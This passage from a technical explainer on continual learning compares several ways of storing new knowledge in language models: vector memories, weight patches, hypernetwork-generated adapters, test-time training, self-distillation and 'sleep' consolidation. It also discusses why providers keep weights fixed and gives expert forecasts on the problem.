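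The vectors kept general meaning better than exact wording. Memorilla beat text retrieval on questions about stories that began with "why" or "how", but lost on those that began with "who" or "which". Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose fine factual details and may not carry over to programming. It could fail on the clock rule, because a vector might preserve the idea that the team has its own clock but lose the exact name of the function.

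The researchers also trained a version for text adventure games, in which the memory grows after each turn. A model with only the text of its earlier turns won 18.6 per cent of the time. With eight memory vectors added, it won 24.2 per cent of the time and wandered less between rooms it had already explored. An untrained memory module lowered the win rate to 15.3 per cent, so the gain came from the training. The memory holds the agent's own experience, but the ability to read it came from reinforcement learning in games of this kind.

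Other vector memories need more work for each new fact. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) also keeps the language model frozen, but its system must run a separate optimisation for each fact before storing it.

### One patch for many questions

A third way to keep the lesson is to change the weights without gradient training on the new text. For any one query, there is an exact weight change that has the same effect as the context, but each query needs a different one. Dherin and colleagues therefore look for a single compromise, which they call a "thought patch". They take a set of sample queries, calculate the exact change for each, and find the matrix Δ that comes closest to reproducing all of them:

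Δ = the matrix that minimises Σ |Δaₖ − Δₖaₖ|²

Here aₖ is the attention output for query k without the context, and Δₖ is the exact change for that query. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, so a computer can solve it directly.

In the earlier example, the first query has a = (1, 0) and needs an extra output of (0, 3), while the second has a = (0, 1) and needs (2, 0). The matrix [[0, 2], [3, 0]] gives both exactly. If a third query has a = (1, 1) and needs (0, 3), the same matrix gives (2, 3) instead. The best compromise for all three is [[−2/3, 4/3], [3, 0]], which misses the first entry of every answer by 2/3, so the patch is no longer exact for the first two queries.

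Dherin and colleagues tested the idea on a single-layer transformer that predicts numbers with linear formulas. With few sample queries, the patch fitted those queries but did poorly on others. As the number of sample queries grew to 100, its errors on new queries came close to its errors on the samples. The result is encouraging for such a simple task, but it doesn't show that a patch could hold a style guide. A language model has dozens of layers, and questions about a document vary much more than the inputs to a linear formula.

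### From a document to an adapter in one pass

It is also possible to train a second network to produce the weight change. Such a network is called a hypernetwork, and it usually produces a LoRA adapter, a compact change that software adds to the original weights:

new W = W + αBA

The scale α is a single number. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full change to it would need about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter needs only 65,536 if B has 4,096 rows of 8 numbers and A has 8 rows of 4,096.

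The Japanese company Sakana AI first used this approach in Text-to-LoRA, which turns a task description into an adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) extended it to documents. Its hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, reads the activations that the frozen language model produces for a document and outputs an adapter in less than a second. With the adapter, the language model can answer questions about the document without having it in its context.

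To train the hypernetwork, the researchers ran the same language model with and without each document. Suppose the model gives `team_clock` a probability of 0.95 with the style guide and 0.01 without it. Gradient training adjusts the hypernetwork until the model gives a probability close to 0.95 with the adapter in place of the guide. Training covers many documents and questions so that the hypernetwork also works on new documents. The gradients change only the network that generates the adapter, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains for a similar system. *SHINE* (2026) trains another such network first to reconstruct texts from adapters and then to answer questions about them.

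On SQuAD, a test with questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5 per cent of the score the same model got with the passage in its context. So it lost some information even from short texts, but it used much less memory on long ones. With a text of 128,000 tokens, keeping the text in context needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, and the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes.

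For long documents, the hypernetwork makes a separate adapter for each chunk, and the model uses their sum. With this method, the model could recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text almost perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens, five times its normal limit, but accuracy declined beyond that. Every chunk's adapter affects every answer, so adding chunks also gives unrelated material more chances to interfere.

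These experiments used models with a few billion weights. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a version for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. With adapters made from unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent without them. But the researchers supplied the true earlier tokens at each step, so the result doesn't show how well the model on its own would answer questions about a document. The researchers work for a company that plans to apply the method.

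Devine and colleagues also describe an earlier study of why such adapters fail. When the answers were wrong, activations in the later layers had drifted from those of a model that could read the whole document. Another project had more success making adapters from the instruction files that agents normally reread at every step. These adapters worked better than keeping the files in the context.

The method could also apply to corrections like the one about the clock. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn a supervisor's spoken or written feedback into changes to an agent's weights while the agent is working.

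### When the convention changes

Suppose the team later renames `team_clock` to `app_clock`. A note in a file is easy to correct, but the other methods store the lesson in numbers that nobody can read. *Delta N-gram* (2026) adds a further option. Its language model has a built-in table of vectors that it looks up by short sequences of tokens, and a separately trained network changes the entries as new text arrives. In the simplest case, each change mixes old and new:

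new entry = (1 − β) × old entry + β × new value

If β is 0.6, 40 per cent of the old entry remains after one update. This lets the table accumulate information, but outdated lessons can also persist.

| Method | What it stores | What gradient training has to prepare | How to replace the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and playbooks | Text | The language model | Edit the text |
| Memorilla | One vector for each chunk of text | The language model, the encoder and the memory module | Encode the corrected text again |
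| Thought patch | A change to a weight matrix | The language model | Calculate a new patch from the corrected context |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter | The language model and the hypernetwork | Generate a new adapter from the corrected text |
| Delta N-gram | Changes to a table of vectors | The language model and the network that writes the changes | Write the new rule over the old one, or clear all the changes |

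With Memorilla, thought patches and adapters, the team would therefore need to keep the original text even if the model no longer reads it. *vSFT* presents this as an advantage of adapters, since people can store and edit the lessons in ordinary language and generate the weight changes only when needed.

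## What does gradient training add?

A team that wants a model to remember `team_clock.now()` could train the rule into the weights. The model would then need no note, search or space in its context. But it might not be able to use a rule it was trained on as flexibly as one it has just read. Researchers have tested this by giving a model the same facts through training and in its context.

### The same facts, read or trained

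Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used invented facts so that the model couldn't already know them from pretraining. They either put the facts in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and compared the probabilities the model gave to four names.

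The model was almost always right when its prompt contained all the facts, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The training text also covered a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always favored names it had seen after a description, regardless of the description's content.

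Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and the training loss helps explain it. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." lowers

−log P(description | name)

The loss has no term for the probability of the name given the description, so gradient training does not directly raise that probability. When the sentence is in the prompt, the name comes before the description, so attention can combine the two at the description's position. The model can then retrieve both from that position when it processes a later question about the film.

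*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that rewording the training sentence doesn't help if the name still comes first. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did far better on reversed questions.

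Fine-tuned models can sometimes reverse facts. Lampinen's team also built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals of these facts, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. For example, if a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings give it a second link between eagles and birds. Reading the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped when the text gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

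The researchers then had a model read the facts and write down what followed from them, including the reversed versions. They added these inferences to the training text. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as reading, and on many of the other tests it did better. The original text already implied these conclusions, but fine-tuning needed them stated explicitly.

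Neither method is always better. Putting facts in the prompt makes them easier for the model to combine, but the model has to read them again each time, and Lampinen and colleagues saw facts interfere with one another as prompts grew longer. For their largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. Training avoids both problems, but the training text has to cover the ways someone will later use the facts. The study tested only one model, from 2024, and the scoring didn't let it reason in writing before it answered.

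### What a method has to recover

Training should close as much of the context gap as possible without harming the model's other abilities. Suppose the style guide raises a model's score on a team's tasks from 30 to 80 per cent, and after training the model scores 70 per cent without it. Training has closed 40 of the 50 points, a consolidation rate of 80 per cent. But if the model's score on general programming problems has fallen from 90 to 45 per cent, its retention rate is only 50 per cent, and the team would be better off pasting the guide into every prompt.

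Training can also make a model worse at the task it was meant to learn. In one experiment in *Cortex*, a model succeeded in 60.3 per cent of simulated customer-service tasks without a summary of past experience and 64.7 per cent with one. After one kind of training on that experience, it succeeded in only 56.3 per cent. The loss was just four points, but the consolidation rate was −92.3 per cent because the summary had raised the success rate by only 4.4 points.

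In a simulated household, another model recovered 128 to 133 per cent of the gap, meaning it did better after training than it had with the summary in its prompt. Training had an advantage in this comparison, because the model trained on records of successful attempts as well as the summary.

### Gradient steps on eight vectors

Memorilla, the system that stores documents as vectors, writes its memory in forward passes. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, tested whether gradient training writes more information into a memory of the same size. Their memory, M, consists of eight vectors that go before the input like extra tokens. To store a text, the software adjusts M so that the model can predict the text from it:

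loss(M) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | M, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

new M = M − α × gradient of loss(M)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the text and α is the step size. The software then removes the text, and the model has to answer questions using only M. The model's weights don't change.

Training on the loss makes the memory store mainly what the model can't already predict. In the sentence "To get the current time, call `team_clock.now()`", the model might already give "time" a probability of 0.9 after "current", which adds only 0.1 to the loss. If it gives `team_clock` a probability of 0.01, that adds 4.6, so most of the correction goes into storing the name. A network that writes the memory in a single forward pass gets no such signal about what it has missed.

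The main test used lists of random pairs, each a two-character key and a two-character value. The model had to give the value for any key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small four-layer transformer. The first two methods use the same eight-vector memory, and the last column shows a transformer's accuracy with the full list in its context.

| Pairs in the list | One forward pass | One gradient step | Five gradient steps | List in context |
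|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 45.5 | 96.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 32 | 44.3 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 64 | 19.3 | 58.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| 96 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 88.4 | 98.8 |

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference. When the forward-only network read a list of 32 pairs two to five times, it never did better than after one reading.

This is strong evidence that gradient steps can store more in a small memory, but only if the network has learned to use them. Kuratov's team first trained the network's weights and the memory's starting values by calculating how each would affect the result of the later gradient steps. When they left out part of that calculation, accuracy with one step fell to 12.9 per cent on just eight pairs.

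The results on ordinary language are weaker. With 32 memory vectors, GPT-2 answered 54.9 per cent of questions about single sentences using this method, compared with 42.6 per cent using forward-only writing and 64.2 per cent when it could read the sentence. The inputs were only about 40 tokens long, so 32 vectors hardly compressed them. On stories that required combining three facts, forward-only writing did better. Each gradient step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the text, so the method is most useful when people will ask many questions about the same document.

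### One document after another

Test-time training usually goes further and changes the weights while the model is in use. In its simplest form, it continues pretraining on the new text:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of −log P(text)

To save memory, the software often trains only a LoRA adapter. This training is easy to repeat for each new document, but each repetition can damage what the model learned before. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as one where "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks".

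A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new answer can change an old one. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the model has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight is multiplied by 0, so gradient training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the input (1, 1) now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

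The model could give both answers, 2 and 3, with weights of 3 and −1. Gradient training doesn't find these weights because the new example contains no information about the old one. If the software mixes the old example back into training, a method called replay, the error on that example pushes the second weight down to −1. In a large model, each weight contributes to a huge number of answers, and nobody can replay all the old examples.

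Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried to limit the damage by training a model to choose where to store new text. For each passage, Qwen2.5-7B writes a list of up to ten of its 28 layers. Software attaches adapters to those layers and trains them on statements that another model has derived from the passage. In the version for passages with questions, the choice of layers earns

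reward = accuracy on the new passage − average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

The researchers then fed the model 100 passages from SQuAD in sequence. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passages in its context.

| Method | Just after each passage | After all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the passages | 28.2 | 28.2 |
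| One adapter trained on all passages together | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| SEAL, an earlier method, applied to one passage at a time | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Adapters always in the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| Adapters in layers the model chose | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Choosing which layers to change helped the model learn each new passage, slowed forgetting and prevented the collapse seen with SEAL. But it didn't let the model build up knowledge. After 100 passages, the model answered fewer questions than the original, which had seen none of the passages. It also retained hardly more than a model trained by always changing the last ten layers.

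Wang's team got better results with long documents, which they cut into segments of 2,048 tokens. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the original model scored 29.5 per cent without the document and 35.5 per cent with it in the prompt. Ordinary training on one segment after another scored 23.0 per cent, training with chosen layers 37.0, and a single adapter trained on the whole document 41.5. The test included only 20 documents of this length, with one question each, so each question was worth five points. The scores suggest that test-time training can work about as well as putting a long text in the prompt, but they don't establish that it works better.

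Gradient training requires a separate training run for every segment or passage. While the model is learning to choose layers, it needs ten trial runs for each segment or passage, and these can't all be done in parallel because every update changes the model that makes the next choice.

### Learning from a copy that can read

In self-distillation, the model with the context acts as a teacher for a copy without it. The version in *Cortex* has three steps:

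1. The model reads the context, such as the style guide, and writes questions that people might later ask.
2. It answers them with the guide still in its context.
3. A copy that gets the questions without the guide trains to give the same probabilities at every token of those answers.

For each token, the main part of the loss is

Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over possible tokens v, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. In the earlier example, where `team_clock` has a probability of 0.95 with the guide and 0.01 without it, the loss is 4.18 if `datetime` gets the rest. It reaches zero only when the probabilities match. The student also learns to match the teacher's activations. Training changes only a small number of new weights in the feed-forward layers.

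The generated questions serve the same purpose as Lampinen's added inferences, because the student practises using the guide instead of predicting its sentences. The teacher's probabilities also add information. On one programming test, adapters trained on them recovered 16.6 points more of the gap than adapters trained only on the teacher's written answers.

The researchers tested the method on documentation for 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026. On two Qwen models, it recovered 47 to 74 per cent of the gap, while two test-time training methods recovered at most 11 per cent. Those two methods preserved the models' other abilities almost perfectly, but mostly because the models had learned so little from them. Doc-to-LoRA, which generates an adapter in one pass, recovered 95 per cent of the gap for single facts, more than self-distillation did, but only 24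 per cent for a batch of facts.

In the longest test, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model learned 50 facts one after another. At the end, the better of the two versions had recovered 88.9 per cent of the gap and kept 99.8 per cent of the model's other measured performance. The best older fact-editing method recovered 28.5 per cent. This is much better evidence of lasting learning than the SQuAD results, but the model showed the familiar weakness of recalling new facts better than it used them. It was correct 95.3 per cent of the time when asked for a new fact directly, but only 49.4 per cent of the time when it had to infer something further, such as a person's country from a newly learned city.

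Replay was essential for retaining early facts. The software kept the questions from earlier updates and had the model answer them again just before each new update. With replay, accuracy on early facts stayed above 96 per cent after 25 more updates. Without it, accuracy dropped to 40.5 per cent in one version and 8.0 per cent in the other, even though the weights that had stored those facts were frozen. New weights elsewhere in the network had changed the input to the frozen weights and what happened to their output.

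Self-distillation also requires generating questions and answers and running a training job for each update. In the test with 50 facts, each fact added 740,000 weights, or 37 million in total. The original text of all the facts is 809 tokens long and would fit easily in a prompt. Training such short texts into the weights is useful as an experiment, but in practice the method would make sense only for material that is much longer or that the model needs constantly.

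### Sleep and dreaming

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) propose that models alternate between taking in new information and only processing what they already have. Another group had published *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* about a week earlier, and Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* took the coincidence as a sign of renewed interest in continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills.

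The sleep method needs a special architecture, with a chain of feed-forward blocks that keep updating at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Before the faster block changes, the model moves what that block has learned into the slower one:

1. The software calculates the faster block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a few new weights to the slower block. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher, and the model with the pending update and the new weights is the student. Only the new weights train, on text that the models generate themselves.
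3. Once the student behaves like the teacher, the software applies the update and clears the temporary weights from the faster block.

Reinforcement learning also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts in the same way. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the model for texts that improved a copy's performance.

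The researchers tested the first phase on its own with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights. The models had to sort texts into categories, such as types of request to a bank, while new categories kept arriving. The method had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, beating both the same continued training without sleep and an older method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. More rounds of consolidation also improved answers about long documents.

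Learning new labels for short texts is a fairly narrow task, so these results don't show that a model could keep up with a changing job in the same way. The model also grows with each sleep unless developers set aside unused weights in advance, and dreaming needs a separate training run for every candidate text.

### Why a provider may keep the weights fixed

Even if a training method causes very little forgetting, a company that serves a model to millions of people has reasons not to let it learn from them directly. One is that the company tests a particular set of weights before release, and if those weights change every day, the test results apply to an older version. One update in *Cortex* taught a model a household task completely but left it with a retention rate of only 23 per cent, and tests of that task alone would not have revealed the forgetting.

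Customers who have built software around a model's answers also need their prompts to keep working. With fixed weights, the provider can announce a new version and keep the old one available while customers adapt.

Lessons from different users also have to stay separate. If training adds `team_clock` to weights that all users share, the model may suggest the function to programmers at other companies, where it doesn't exist, or reveal private information about the team's code. A separate adapter for each customer would prevent this, but the provider would have to store, load and test all of them.

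If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could also easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

### How big an obstacle is it?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He expects it to hold back general AI and doubts that anyone will solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later that year.

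Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others doubt it needs a separate solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned this way.

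The disagreement is partly about how much of a job someone can write down. A coding agent can follow the clock rule as well from a note as from its weights. But an experienced employee also picks up many small judgements that nobody has written down, such as which warnings to ignore or which reviewer to ask. If a model can't turn these into notes, and can't infer them reliably from months of records in its context, then Patel is right that something important is missing. Self-distillation wouldn't supply these judgements by itself, because its teacher can only pass on what it has learned from the context.

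The 2026 experiments give Amodei some support. A model can now learn 50 facts one after another with little measurable damage, which wasn't possible with older editing methods. But 50 short facts are a tiny fraction of what a person learns in a year at work, and the model often couldn't reason with them.

With two months of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast had not clearly come true. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, Behrouz and Mirrokni still wrote that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Douglas's phrase "in a satisfying way" is loose enough that someone could count an agent that keeps good notes. If it means a model that keeps its old skills while its weights improve through everyday use, researchers had shown this only in small, controlled tests.
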